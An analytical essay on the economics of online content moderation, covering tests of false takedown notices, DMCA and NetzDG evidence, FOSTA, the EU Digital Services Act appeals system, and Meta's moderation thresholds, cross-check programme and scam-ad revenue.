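In 2004, the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom tested how ten internet providers in the Netherlands would respond to a false copyright claim. It opened a web page with each provider and posted a text about democracy from 1871 by the Dutch writer Multatuli, who died in 1887. A line at the bottom stated that the text was in the public domain. Posing as the legal adviser to an invented society, the group then wrote to the providers from a Hotmail address, claimed the copyright, and reminded them that European law makes hosts liable if they know of unlawful content and fail to act. *The Multatuli Project* (Nas, 2004) reports that seven of the ten removed the text.

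One hosting company removed the page within three hours. Another sent the complainant its customer's address, telephone number and year of birth without being asked. Two providers first sent him a questionnaire, then accepted answers that gave the telephone number of Rotterdam City Hall. Of the three that left the page up, one never dealt with the complaint and one distrusted his Hotmail address. Only the third, XS4ALL, showed any sign of having read the page. It had spent years in court against the Church of Scientology over a customer's website, so it knew more than most providers about such complaints.

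The test probably overstates how often a real page would disappear. Most of the providers warned their customer first, and a real author might have objected, but the invented customer never replied. With only ten providers tested, the true rate among similar firms could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%.

Researchers at Oxford had tried the same thing in 2003 with a chapter of John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*, using one British provider and one American one. The British provider removed the chapter within a day. The American one asked the complainant to declare that he was acting in good faith, as American copyright law requires, and the researchers stopped there. The American rule may discourage false complaints, but the researchers tested only one company in each country, so the difference could equally come from the companies.

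*Intermediary Liability in India* (Dara, 2011) tested rules that the Indian government had introduced in April 2011. The rules gave hosts and search engines 36 hours to act on a complaint and banned material in undefined categories such as "disparaging". Dara sent deliberately flawed notices to seven well-known services, and six removed material.

Some platforms removed far more than Dara had asked them to. One news site received a complaint about one reader's comment on the campaign for a new state of Telangana, and deleted all 15 comments under the article. Another deleted eight of the 22 comments in a debate about legalising gambling after a complaint about one of them. A search engine argued that the rules did not apply to it, but still dropped three whole websites from its results, including one that only published papers on the mathematics of gambling.

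The count of six may be one too high. One service rejected the notice, but the links still disappeared from its search results, possibly because those results came from another company that had complied.

The same notice also complained about the second news site's own article on gambling, which the site refused to remove, replying that the article expressed viewpoints on a public issue. This fits Wu's argument that an intermediary defends other people's speech less firmly than a speaker would, but the comparison isn't clean because the rules did not cover material that a site had written itself. The one service that refused outright had received a complaint that its product description for nappies could harm minors, and it hired a law firm and threatened to sue. The listing may have been worth more to it than a reader's comment is to a news site, but the complaint was also the silliest of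 the seven.

Both tests show that many hosts comply with bad notices. Neither test included good notices for comparison, so they don't show whether hosts treat the two differently. They also don't show how often hosts receive bad notices. If 99 notices in 100 were good, a host that complied with all of them without reading any would make few mistakes.

India later changed its rules. The Centre for Internet & Society, which had hosted Dara's research, describes a 2015 constitutional challenge to them in the Supreme Court, which ruled that a host need act only on a court order or a government notice. The ruling weakened private complaints but left officials with a great deal of power. Tech Policy Press' *How X's Failed Legal Challenge Reshapes Free Speech and State Power* describes a government portal for takedown orders. X lost a court case in which it argued that millions of police officers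 and officials could use the portal without a judge's approval.

### Real copyright complaints

The United States has the best data on real complaints. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, hosts and search engines avoid liability for their users' copyright infringement if they promptly remove what copyright owners report. For *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), Urban, Karaganis and Schofield drew a random sample of 1,826 removal requests from the more than 108 million that copyright owners and their agents sent over six months in 2013. Nearly all of the requests were for Google to remove links from its web search.

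In 4.2% of the requests, the material at the link was plainly not the work in question. For example, a complaint about songs by the singer Usher pointed to a film called *The House of Usher*. The researchers also found that 28.4% of requests were clearly questionable. Most of these did not properly identify the work or the copy, or targeted a copy that might have been fair use, the American exception that protects uses such as parody and criticism. The researchers said only that a person should review such requests, since a questionable request may still be valid.

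The study sampled requests rather than removals, but Google must have honoured most of the questionable requests. It reported removing 97.5% of requested links around that time. If that rate held in the sample, refused requests could make up at most 2.5 percentage points of the 28.4% that were questionable.

Whether this was too strict depends on how much harm each kind of mistake did. If every questionable request was wrong, 71.6% of requests were right. By the threshold rule, obeying all requests unread would then still be better than ignoring them all, unless a wrong removal did more than 2.5 times as much damage as leaving up a link to a pirated copy. If only the clear mismatches were wrong, the figure would be about 23 times. Over two-thirds of the requests targeted file-sharing sites, where a wrong removal often does little harm. For example, a request about the television series *Girls*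 targeted an episode of *New Girl* that was probably pirated too. Reading the doubtful requests would have been better still, but somebody would have had to pay for millions of reviews.

Requests about Google's image search looked much worse, with 70% of a separate sample raising serious questions. One person had sent 53% of the requests, which shows how much trouble a determined complainant can cause when complaining takes little money or effort.

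A blog post titled *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection* objected to news reports that almost 30% of "all piracy takedown requests" were problematic. It pointed out that the study, by Urban and colleagues, drew its sample mainly from notices to Google, which had also helped fund the research. The researchers had disclosed the funding and said no funder reviewed the results before publication. But the post is right that the percentage doesn't describe other companies. Most of the services the researchers interviewed received few notices and still had people read them.

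Those interviews explain why even careful services remove lawful material. Most said they took material down when they were unsure, and four removed everything that anyone reported. A court can award up to $150,000 for each infringed work, while a service that removes a lawful file will almost certainly owe nothing. A host that expects to earn $15 from a file would therefore expect to lose money by keeping it if the chance of paying that maximum were above one in 10,000. One provider described rejecting a notice as "betting the company". The services most willing to push back had manageable numbers of notices and loyal communities of users. Several respondents said that users would move to rival services if a service lost their goodwill, which is the effect of competition that the models predict.

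### Why users rarely object

American law lets users object to a removal by sending a counter-notice, and the host may then restore the material unless the copyright owner sues. *Decentralizing Content Moderation* (Chang, Segura and Zhang, 2024) models four ways of settling disputes over content and finds that, in theory, counter-notices lead to the fewest wrongful removals but place a substantial burden on users.

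In practice, hardly anyone sends a counter-notice. Only one of the companies that Urban and colleagues interviewed received more than a handful a year, and some services that handled thousands of takedown notices received none. Search engines don't have to tell a website's owner about a complaint, so the targets of nearly all the 108 million requests had no legal right to a warning. Hosts have to tell their users, but they typically remove the material first.

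For most people, one post doesn't justify the trouble and risk of objecting. The user must give the complainant a name and address, and risks a lawsuit over the same enormous damages. One provider knew of cases in which allegedly abusive ex-husbands had filed complaints about photographs to find out where their former wives lived. Even if the objection succeeds, the host has to wait at least ten days before restoring the material, and by then a political advertisement or a comment on the news may no longer matter.

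The people who do object may be those with the least to fear from American courts. One copyright owner sent Google nearly 9,000 notices in two years and received seven counter-notices. Two exposed the owner's mistakes, and the other five came from Russian or Ukrainian piracy sites. So a low rate of objections doesn't show that removals are accurate.

Penalties for careless complainants might work better than relying on users. De Chiara, Manna and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient copyright filters for online hosting platforms*, modelled a platform that filters uploads and a copyright owner who reports whatever gets through. They found that making only the platform liable could backfire, and that a court should also penalise the owner if it rejects the owner's notice. The existing American penalty for false notices does little, because the services that Urban and colleagues interviewed thought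 claims under it were too expensive to bring and too hard to prove.

### Hate speech under Germany's NetzDG

Germany's NetzDG law put similar pressure on social networks to remove hate speech. From January 2018, Germany could fine large networks up to EUR 50 million for systematically failing to remove illegal posts promptly, but the law set no fine for removing lawful ones. Critics expected the networks to delete anything doubtful.

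Critics can most readily cite *Preventing “Torrents of Hate” or Stifling Free Expression Online* (2024), by The Future of Free Speech, a think tank that campaigns for free expression. In the summer of 2023, the think tank collected about 1.28 million comments from 60 large Facebook pages and YouTube channels in Germany, France and Sweden. About 43,500 disappeared within two weeks, and lawyers judged whether the deleted comments had been illegal. In Germany, 99.7% of those deleted from Facebook and 98.9% of those deleted from YouTube were lawful. Across the three countries, more than half of the deleted comments were ordinary expressions of opinion.

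Germany had the highest percentages of the three countries, and The Future of Free Speech suggested that NetzDG could be the reason. But the percentage of deleted comments that were lawful can be high either because a platform deletes many lawful comments or because it finds few illegal ones to delete. Combining the percentages with the deletion rates distinguishes these two explanations.

| Deleted comments per 10,000 collected | Facebook, lawful | Facebook, illegal | YouTube, lawful | YouTube, illegal |
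|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 58 | 0.2 | 1,133 | 13 |
| Sweden | 44 | 2.5 | 385 | 22 |
| France | 110 | 9.4 | 633 | 90 |

On Facebook, German pages lost about half as many lawful comments as French ones. Germany's figure of 99.7% comes mostly from how few of the deleted comments were illegal. NetzDG might be the reason, if it discouraged people from posting illegal comments or led Facebook to remove them before the researchers could collect them. Another possible reason is that German law bans less of what people write under political posts. The YouTube results fit the critics' account better, since German channels lost nearly three times as many lawful comments as Swedish ones.

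Nobody knows whether the platform, the page's owner or the commenter deleted these comments, and only the platform's deletions could be a response to fines. Some of the lawful comments were spam. An earlier study of five Danish media pages on Facebook found that 98.9% of deleted comments were lawful, though Denmark had no law like NetzDG. Platforms' own rules ban much more than the law does, so most of what they delete will be lawful in any country. Researchers would have needed the same measurements from before 2018 to isolate NetzDG's effect.

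Economists had data from before the law, but they studied its benefits rather than its mistakes. Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz (2024), in *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, collected tweets containing the German word for "refugee" and scored them with a Google program that estimates how offensive readers would find a text. They compared how much different groups of users changed when the law took effect. The average score fell by 19% among users whose earlier tweets had been the most toxic, and by about 5% among followers of the far-right party AfD. The smaller figure may be more reliable, because people chosen for unusually toxic tweets in one period tend to score lower in the next, even without a new law.

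The economists could see only tweets that were still online, so the fall combines the removal of hateful tweets with any change in what people chose to write. A toxicity score also doesn't measure whether a tweet was illegal, so the study can't show how many of the missing tweets were lawful.

The same economists found that, after the law, anti-refugee attacks fell by an extra 1% for each standard deviation (a typical difference between towns) in AfD Facebook followers per resident. The effect was twice as large for attacks by several people as for attacks by one person, and attitudes to refugees did not change. This suggests that the law worked partly by making it harder to organise attacks online. The economists also compared Germany with an average of 21 other countries, weighted to match Germany's record of hate crimes before the law. After the law, Germany had roughly 250 fewer hate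 crimes a year than this average.

Attacks on refugees were already falling as fewer refugees arrived, which could make the law look more effective than it was. Comparing towns within Germany removes any trend they all shared, and before the law, attacks in towns with many AfD followers had followed the same trend as in other towns. But this comparison doesn't rule out some other change in 2018 that mattered more in those towns. In the comparison between countries, anything else that happened only in Germany would look like an effect of NetzDG.

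Jiménez Durán and colleagues estimate that the law increased the number of users on the platforms it covered by 8.1%. Removing hateful posts may have made the platforms more attractive, which would mean they had previously moderated less than their users wanted. Stricter moderation might still have been unprofitable, because human review is expensive and toxic posts can keep existing users on a site for longer.

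NetzDG quite possibly prevented some violence and also removed some lawful speech. Jiménez Durán and colleagues say the policy implications are not obvious, because they could not measure a loss of free expression. In a later article, *Online Hate Speech, Offline Harm, and the Case for Content Moderation*, Müller and Schwarz (2025) warn that removing posts may distort online debate. They propose using language models to soften hateful wording instead. This would give platforms an option between leaving a post up and deleting it, but it would change what people said.

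### FOSTA and the closure of lawful services

Some companies responded to liability by closing whole services. In March 2018 Congress passed FOSTA, a law against online sex trafficking. The law removed part of platforms' Section 230 immunity and made it a crime to run a website with the intent to promote or facilitate prostitution. Within days of the Senate's vote, Craigslist closed its personals section in the United States, saying it could not take the risk without endangering its other services. Reddit closed several forums about escort work around the same time.

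Most people who used Craigslist's personals were looking for a date, and the company had no cheap way to identify the ads that might lead to a court case. It also charged nothing for personal ads, and the models predict that a firm will readily give up a service that earns it so little.

Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, reported in June 2021 that the Justice Department had brought only one case under the new crime in three years. Prosecutors told the office that they had succeeded with older charges such as racketeering and money laundering. The small number of prosecutions could mean that the law deterred offenders or that it added little to existing law. Either way, companies had closed lawful services before they could know how prosecutors would use the new crime. An appeals court interpreted it narrowly in 2023, five years after those services closed.

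The timing of the closures makes it fairly clear that FOSTA caused them, but its effect on trafficking or on the safety of sex workers is much harder to measure. The FBI used older laws to seize Backpage, the largest site for sex advertisements, on 6 April 2018, five days before the president signed FOSTA. Any change in the following months could therefore be due to either event.

The effect of removing liability is easier to isolate in medicine. For decades, active-duty soldiers could not sue over bad treatment in American military hospitals, but their families treated in the same hospitals could. *Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) compares the care the two groups received over the same period, which helps separate the effect of the law from other changes over time. It also uses hospital closures that moved soldiers to civilian doctors, whom they could sue. Immunity reduced spending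 on hospital care by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients' health. Fear of lawsuits had apparently led doctors to order extra care that had little value and that others paid for. But immunity might make a platform much more careless than it made these doctors, who also have professional duties and meet their patients in person.

### The Take It Down Act and the Online Safety Act

Two newer laws extend liability for hosting to more kinds of content. The American Take It Down Act of 2025 covers intimate images published without the subject's consent, including AI-generated fakes. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission can seek penalties from platforms that fail to comply. The Act protects platforms that remove lawful images in good faith. It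 has no counter-notice procedure and no specific penalty for false requests, so it offers even less protection against wrongful removal than American copyright law.

Even so, quick removal may be right for most of these requests. If the harm again outweighs a wrong removal by 19 to 1, the best threshold is 5%, and most requests surely meet it. The danger is that people will learn to use the procedure against lawful pornography, news photographs or satire, as they have used copyright complaints against critics and competitors. By early December 2026, the 48-hour rule had been in force for less than seven months, very little time for a study like the German ones. Companies were also changing their rules on AI-generated sexual images for other reasons, so the Act's effect would be hard to isolate even in a longer comparison.

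Britain's Online Safety Act has applied to illegal content since March 2025 and has required platforms to protect children from harmful material since July 2025. It comes unusually close to stating a threshold, because a platform must treat a post as illegal if it has "reasonable grounds to infer" that the post meets every element of an offence and no such grounds to think that a defence would succeed. A criminal conviction requires much stronger proof, so the Act can require platforms to remove posts whose authors would not be convicted. Unlike the Take It Down Act, it also requires platforms to take account of free expression and to let users complain about removals.

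The early evidence of over-blocking is mostly anecdotal. The volunteer who ran LFGSS, a London cycling forum, announced in December 2024 that it would close because the personal liability was too great. In the summer of 2025, BBC Verify found that X and Reddit were hiding some posts about the wars in Gaza and Ukraine from British users who had not proved their age. These cases show that the Act affected harmless forums and serious news, but they don't show how often this happened. Owners who already wanted to give up a forum could also blame the law.

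Ofcom, the regulator, began with small fines. It fined the message board 4chan £20,000 in October 2025 for ignoring requests for information, and the pornography company AVS Group £1 million that December for inadequate age checks. Neither fine was for leaving up a particular illegal post. A large platform that judged its risk by these fines, rather than by the maximum fine of 10% of its worldwide turnover, would have little reason to over-block.

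## What changed when wrongful removal became costly to platforms

Copyright law, NetzDG and FOSTA made platforms liable for content they left up. If platforms over-block because wrong removals cost them little, raising that cost should loosen their thresholds. For example, the firm that bore half of the harm but only a tenth of the over-blocking loss would raise its threshold from about 1% to the best level, 5%, if it had to bear half of both. Governments have tried to raise the cost of wrong removals through rights of appeal and laws that force platforms to carry posts. Powerful users and politicians can also raise it informally, because platforms have reason to avoid offending them.

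### American law

American users can seldom win a lawsuit over a removed post. Section 230(c)(2) protects a platform that acts in good faith to restrict material it considers obscene, harassing or "otherwise objectionable", even if the material is constitutionally protected. Courts have often dismissed such lawsuits under (c)(1), which also covers what platforms host and has no test of good faith. Platforms' terms of service usually reserve a right to remove posts, which defeats most claims for breach of contract. The First Amendment doesn't help users either, since it restrains governments rather than private companies.

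The First Amendment helps the platforms. In 2021 Texas and Florida passed laws that limited large platforms' ability to remove or demote posts and required them to explain removals to the affected user. The Supreme Court considered both laws in *Moody v. NetChoice* in July 2024 but did not finally decide whether they were constitutional. Goldman (2024), a law professor, notes that the justices unanimously sent both cases back for more detailed analysis, and expected a final answer to take years.

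The majority still made clear that choosing which posts to show is a form of expression, much like editing a newspaper, and that a state may not override those choices to get a balance of views it prefers. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024), the majority called the First Amendment analysis of the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court that had upheld the Texas law, "wrong". Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that filed a brief in the case, adds that the lower courts still had to consider how the laws might apply to other services, such as payment processors. The Court said much less about the duty to explain removals.

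Courts kept both state laws on hold for nearly all of this time, so there are no data on whether must-carry rules loosen thresholds in practice. A wrong removal harms an American platform only if the platform loses users or advertisers over it, or if someone influential complains.

### Rights of appeal in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), in full force since February 2024, gives users more rights to contest moderation decisions. A platform that restricts a post or an account must state its reasons and tell the user how to object. The user can then appeal to the platform, which may not leave the decision to software alone. The user can also go to an independent dispute body certified by a national regulator. The platform covers the costs, so the user pays little or nothing. Hughes (2026) explains in *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up* that the dispute body's decision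 does not bind the platform, which must only "engage, in good faith". Hughes runs one of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe.

Someone who reported a post can use the same procedures to challenge a decision to leave it up. The DSA therefore raises the cost of both errors. Under the threshold rule, this could move a platform's threshold in either direction, but it gives the platform more reason to pay for accurate decisions.

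Users challenged 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' own procedures in two years, and the platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Appeals are far more common than counter-notices under American copyright law, probably because an appeal doesn't invite a lawsuit. The Commission also reports that platforms made 99% of their moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 to enforce their own rules, rather than to remove content reported as illegal.

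The most detailed figures from outside the platforms come from Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026), which covers April 2025 to March 2026. The centre judges whether a platform followed its own rules. It received more than 24,000 disputes, of which about 12,400 were eligible. When its reviewers saw the content, they disagreed with 52% of removals and 63% of decisions to leave a post up.

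| Policy area | Removals the reviewers rejected | Decisions to leave a post up that they rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 35 of 77 (45%) | 1,006 of 1,433 (70%) |
| Violence and crime | 12 of 20 (60%) | 138 of 183 (75%) |
| Fraud and scams | 19 of 33 (58%) | 36 of 45 (80%) |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 111 of 229 (48%) | 11 of 18 (61%) |
| Harassment and bullying | 17 of 40 (43%) | 29 of 79 (37%) |
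| Restricted goods and services | 65 of 100 (65%) | 0 of 19 |

In most of these areas the reviewers found many errors of both kinds, which suggests that platforms are bad at telling difficult posts apart and may also have the wrong thresholds. The exception is restricted goods, such as drugs and firearms, where every mistake the reviewers found was a wrong removal. That fits the economic models, because illegal sales can lead prosecutors and regulators to act against the platform. But there were only 19 cases, and different people brought the two kinds of dispute.

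Overall, the reviewers told platforms to take down about 1,350 posts and to restore about 300, mostly because campaign groups submitted hate speech in bulk. So at this body, at least, a procedure that protects users from wrongful removal has mainly produced demands for more removal.

### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

The 30% and 52% reversal rates don't show what share of all removals were wrong, because they cover only the removals that users appealed. Suppose a platform removes 10,000 posts, 1,000 of them wrongly. If 300 of the users whose posts were wrongly removed appeal, along with 700 of the others, and the platform judges every appeal correctly, it will reverse 30% of the appealed removals. If 4,000 of the removals had been wrong but the same number of users from each group had appealed, the reversal rate would still be 30%, even though the error rate would be 40% instead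 of 10%.

In both cases the appeals establish only a minimum of 300 wrong removals. Agarwal and colleagues, who use this minimum in their test, warn that it fails if the platform restores posts out of goodwill or on evidence that the first reviewer didn't have. The minimum can also be far below the true number if the people who hear appeals misread the rules in the same way as the system that removed the post. A platform can also lower the count by granting fewer appeals, even if it corrects no mistakes.

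The DSA requires platforms to report the accuracy of their automated systems but, as Agarwal and colleagues point out, does not define accuracy. A platform could count every decision that nobody overturned as accurate, and its score would then improve each time it rejected a valid complaint.

Figures from the dispute bodies are also hard to interpret because platforms often don't cooperate. In 72% of its decisions, Appeals Centre Europe never received the content from the platform and ruled for the user by default. It rightly leaves these out of its reversal rates, but the remaining cases, in which the platform cooperated, may be unusual. User Rights, a German dispute body, found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of concluded cases, but many of these were defaults. Where it examined the substance, the figure was 72.1%. Dispute bodies also depend on a supply of complaints, so they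 have some reason to be generous to complainants.

### What a lost appeal costs a platform

Platforms differ widely in how often they follow the dispute bodies' recommendations. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, gives 2025 figures from one of these bodies, User Rights. TikTok ended up treating the content as User Rights recommended in nearly 90% of cases, and Meta in about 13%. These rates include cases where User Rights agreed with the platform. Complainants got what they wanted in 69% of cases at TikTok, 53% at LinkedIn and under 7% at Meta. The figures are User Rights' own records of its dealings with the platforms, and two of the article's five authors work there.

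Appeals Centre Europe has had similar trouble. It issued more than 1,000 decisions in disputes from three anti-hate groups but knew of only a handful that platforms had acted on. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported a better result for Meta, which by August 2025 had carried out around half of the centre's decisions, counting only cases where Meta replied.

People who lose their whole account fare worst. Appeals Centre Europe received more than 4,600 eligible disputes about suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts, and Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of them. Incompetence may explain some of this, since Eder and colleagues describe platforms whose internal records are too scattered to trace a decision. But a firm that faced real losses from wrongful suspensions would presumably have fixed its records.

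The dispute bodies add almost nothing to the expected cost of one wrong removal. If each of the 12,400 eligible disputes cost a platform EUR 100, the bill would be EUR 1.24 million a year, shared among six services. For comparison, *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (2026) counts 184 million statements of reasons from Facebook alone in its data.

A regulator's fine could be much larger, because the DSA allows up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (October 2025) announced a provisional finding that Facebook and Instagram did not let users challenge decisions effectively. The law firm Slaughter and May says the appeal forms did not appear to let users give reasons or evidence. But such a fine would punish a bad appeals procedure,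 and a platform could avoid it by improving the form while removing just as many posts.

There is no good measurement of whether the DSA changed thresholds. According to the trade newsletter Electron Libre, the Commission's data show that automated moderation became stricter. Stricter moderation would make sense if platforms worried more about the DSA's duties to deal with illegal content than about its appeals, but more spam or better detection could also have increased removals.

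### Meta's decision to require more confidence

The clearest case of a platform loosening its threshold began in the United States, where platforms face almost no legal liability for wrong removals. On 7 January 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that its filters would need much higher confidence before taking content down. The filters would focus on illegal material and serious violations, and Meta would mostly wait for user reports before acting on lesser ones. Zuckerberg called this "a tradeoff" and said Meta would "catch less bad stuff". Meta also ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and relaxed its rules on hateful speech.

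Meta's stated reason was the number of mistakes. Its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) estimates that in December 2024, excluding large spam attacks, one to two of every ten removals may have been wrong. The company turned off some automated systems, raised the thresholds of others and sometimes required several reviews before a removal. Meta says mistakes in the United States fell by half within about three months. Its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) says they had fallen by more than 75% by the summer.

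Removing fewer posts would produce much of that fall even if Meta's decisions became no more accurate. *Meta's content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*, from EMARKETER, reports that Meta took down 3.4 million hateful posts worldwide in the first quarter of 2025, down from 7.4 million a year earlier. If the share of removals made in error had stayed the same, the number of wrong removals would have dropped by 54%.

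If 15% of Meta's hateful-speech removals were wrong before the change and 10% after it, wrong removals fell by about 770,000 and correct ones by about 3.2 million. Meta would then have left up about four hateful posts for every harmless one it spared, which is worthwhile only if wrongly removing a post is more than four times as bad as leaving a hateful one up. This estimate is rough because the error rates are guesses based on Meta's figures for all kinds of content. It also ignores the change in Meta's rules, which would have allowed some of those 3.2 million posts.

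The relaxed rules also affect Meta's figures for harmful content, which are estimates of the share of views that go to posts breaking its rules. Posts that Meta now permits no longer count. Most categories barely changed, but violent and graphic content on Facebook rose.

| Quarter | Share of Facebook views that were of violent and graphic content | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
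| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Q1 2025 | about 0.09% | More such posts, and its effort to reduce mistakes |
| Q2 2025 | higher, no figure given | Its effort to reduce mistakes |
| Q3 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely a change in how reviewers label samples |
| Q4 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjusted detection technology |
| Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

The last figure is about three times the first, but they are hard to compare because the labelling changed. The second quarter of 2025 is the most informative, because Meta admitted that its own changes had caused the rise and had no reason to make that up.

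Accuracy has improved since. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts correct removals at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram by mid-2026, with most of the gain on Instagram. But a bug briefly more than doubled the number of wrong removals in late 2025, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

Independent evidence on the change is limited. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *More Transparency and Less Spin* (2025) warned that enforcement could stop in 97% of key areas, but this was a campaign group's forecast, not a measurement. Appeals Centre Europe's reviewers rejected 74% of Instagram's decisions to leave up posts reported as hate speech, 61% of Facebook's and 83% of TikTok's. Meta's new policy can't be the main reason for such high rates, because TikTok's was the highest. The centre has no comparable figures from before 2025.

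### Cross-check

Meta was protecting some users from wrongful removals long before 2025. Its cross-check system gives extra human review to posts by users on special lists, including business partners and government leaders. Meta usually removes an ordinary user's post as soon as its first assessment finds that the post breaks the rules, but it leaves a listed user's post up until someone has looked at it again.

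Meta says in *Requesting Oversight Board Guidance on Our Cross-Check System* (2021) that it built its cross-check system to prevent over-enforcement. The Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its decisions, reported in *Meta's cross-check program* (December 2022) that Meta was making about 100 million enforcement attempts a day. Even at 99% accuracy, that would mean a million mistakes a day.

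But the Board concluded that the system seemed designed more directly to serve business concerns than human rights. Meta had clear criteria for listing business partners and government leaders, while journalists and civil society groups had no similarly clear way to be listed. Decisions on listed users' posts took more than five days on average, and a post gets most of its views in that time. Meta could not show that it tracked whether cross-check made its decisions more accurate. An internal review in 2019 had already called the favouritism "not publicly defensible", according to Wall Street Journal reporting quoted in Platformer's *The real scandal inside Facebook's cross-check program*.

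A large audience can justify special treatment in the form of more human review, but not necessarily a different removal threshold. Wrongly removing a footballer's post deprives more people than removing an ordinary user's, but a harmful post by the footballer also reaches more people. If an audience ten times as large makes both errors ten times as costly, the threshold stays the same. Review becomes more valuable, though, because a reviewer costs the same however famous the author is. In the earlier example with human review, a post was worth reviewing if its risk was between about 0.5% and 90%. With ten times the audience, that range widens to 0.05% to 99%.

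Famous people's large audiences justify reviewing their posts more often and doing so quickly, but not leaving a probable violation up for five days before the review is done. The Oversight Board recommended that Meta hide the most serious probable violations during the review.

Cross-check is good evidence that Meta avoids over-blocking when the blocked person can hurt the company. Meta knew how to prevent mistakes and was willing to pay reviewers to do so, but it first protected people whose complaints would be embarrassing or expensive. It has also been slower to ban advertisers who spend a lot. Ordinary users got part of the benefit only in late 2021, after the Wall Street Journal had exposed the system, when Meta extended cross-check to some posts chosen for their content rather than their author.

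### Political favour or users' interests

Many people saw the changes of January 2025 as an attempt to please Donald Trump, who returned to office two weeks later. Trump had sued Meta for suspending his accounts in 2021, and later that January the company agreed to pay about $25 million to settle, even though American law gives users few grounds for such suits. The government could also hurt Meta in other ways. As the conservative group MRC Free Speech America (2025) observed, Meta published its first figures on the change during its antitrust trial against the Federal Trade Commission, which was also investigating "censorship" by technology companies.

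The alternative explanation is that Meta had come to think it was treating its users badly. Its head of global affairs, Nick Clegg, said in December 2024 that error rates were too high, but this is weaker evidence because Trump had already won the election. Stronger evidence is that the mistakes were real and affected more than just conservatives. The EFF, a digital rights group, welcomed fewer moderation errors whatever the motive, and noted reports that Meta's systems had heavily censored LGBTQ+ content. Raising the thresholds of automated systems would help those users too. Meta also lets people clear a first minor violation by completing a short course. Users cleared more than two million strikes this way in the first half of 2025.

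Meta ended fact-checking only in the United States, which favours the political explanation. If concern for users had driven the whole package, Meta would have had as much reason to change its practices in Europe. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) shows that Facebook demoted about 9 million items in the EU because of fact-checks in the first half of 2025. In its EU disinformation report for the second half, Meta (2026) said it was still evaluating whether to apply the January changes there. European disinformation rules could explain the delay, but not why Meta sent so little content to the dispute bodies, which were offering wrongly suspended users a second opinion.

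Zuckerberg's own account suggests that politics also influenced the earlier, stricter policy. According to The Post Millennial, a conservative outlet, he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that Facebook had faced "massive institutional pressure" to censor after Trump's first election and during the pandemic. If his account is right, one set of pressures lowered the threshold and another later raised it, and neither change necessarily brought it closer to the level that is best for society.

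Both explanations fit the threshold rule, which treats losing users and angering a president the same way. But a firm worried about losing users tries to avoid mistakes that many users notice, while a firm under political pressure tries to protect the speech of whoever is in power. Meta probably responded to both pressures, since raising thresholds across many systems was a clumsy way to please one politician. It still automatically hid bullying and other harmful posts from teenagers, however, at a time when dozens of American states were suing it over harm to young users.

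## Meta's internal documents on scam advertising

Meta loses a paying customer when it wrongly bans an advertiser, whereas wrongly removing an ordinary post costs it very little. Scammers also pay for ads, which is one reason the economic models predict that Meta will be lax about them. Since November 2025, Reuters has reported on internal documents that allow an unusually direct check of this prediction, because they contain both a threshold and some of the reasoning about costs behind it.

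Reuters journalists Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham reviewed files that Meta's finance, lobbying, engineering and safety teams wrote over about four years. Their stories won a Pulitzer Prize, and The Pulitzer Prizes republished them. Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the documents "present a selective view that distorts Meta's approach to fraud and scams".

In late 2024, Meta's staff projected that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in 10.1% of that year's revenue, or about $16 billion. Meta spokesman Andy Stone called the estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads. He said the true figure was lower but declined to give it. Scam ads with clear signs of fraud, a narrower category, earned Meta about $7 billion a year, and users saw about 15 billion of them a day.

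Stone also said that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months, and that Meta had removed more than 134 million scam ads so far in 2025. In *Meta has a scam problem*, Platformer doubted that the fall in reports was worth celebrating. In 2023, Meta's staff estimated that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid user reports about fraudulent messages, and people who learn that reporting achieves nothing may stop doing it.

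### Bans, penalty prices and strikes

Meta's automated systems estimate the probability that an advertiser is committing fraud, and Meta bans the advertiser only if that estimate is 95% or more. Below that, a likely scammer can keep advertising but has to pay more to win Meta's ad auctions. Meta introduced these "penalty bids" in 2024. It sells fewer scam ads as a result, but the higher prices recover some of the lost revenue.

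Stone said penalty pricing was meant to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that in tests it reduced scam reports and slightly lowered overall advertising revenue. If so, it did not earn Meta extra money from fraud, though it cost the company less than bans would have.

Meta tolerated more offences from larger advertisers. According to a 2024 document, Meta blocked a small advertiser only after flagging it for financial fraud at least eight times. Some "High Value Accounts" stayed open after more than 500 strikes. Reuters reported no specific reply from Meta on this point.

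Some tolerance makes sense when flags are unreliable. If half of all flags were wrong, independently of each other, the chance of eight wrong flags in a row would be only 1 in 256. But real mistakes are not independent, because a filter that misclassifies an honest firm's product once will probably do so again. The 500 strikes are also hard to interpret without knowing how many ads those accounts ran, since 500 bad ads in a million would be a low rate.

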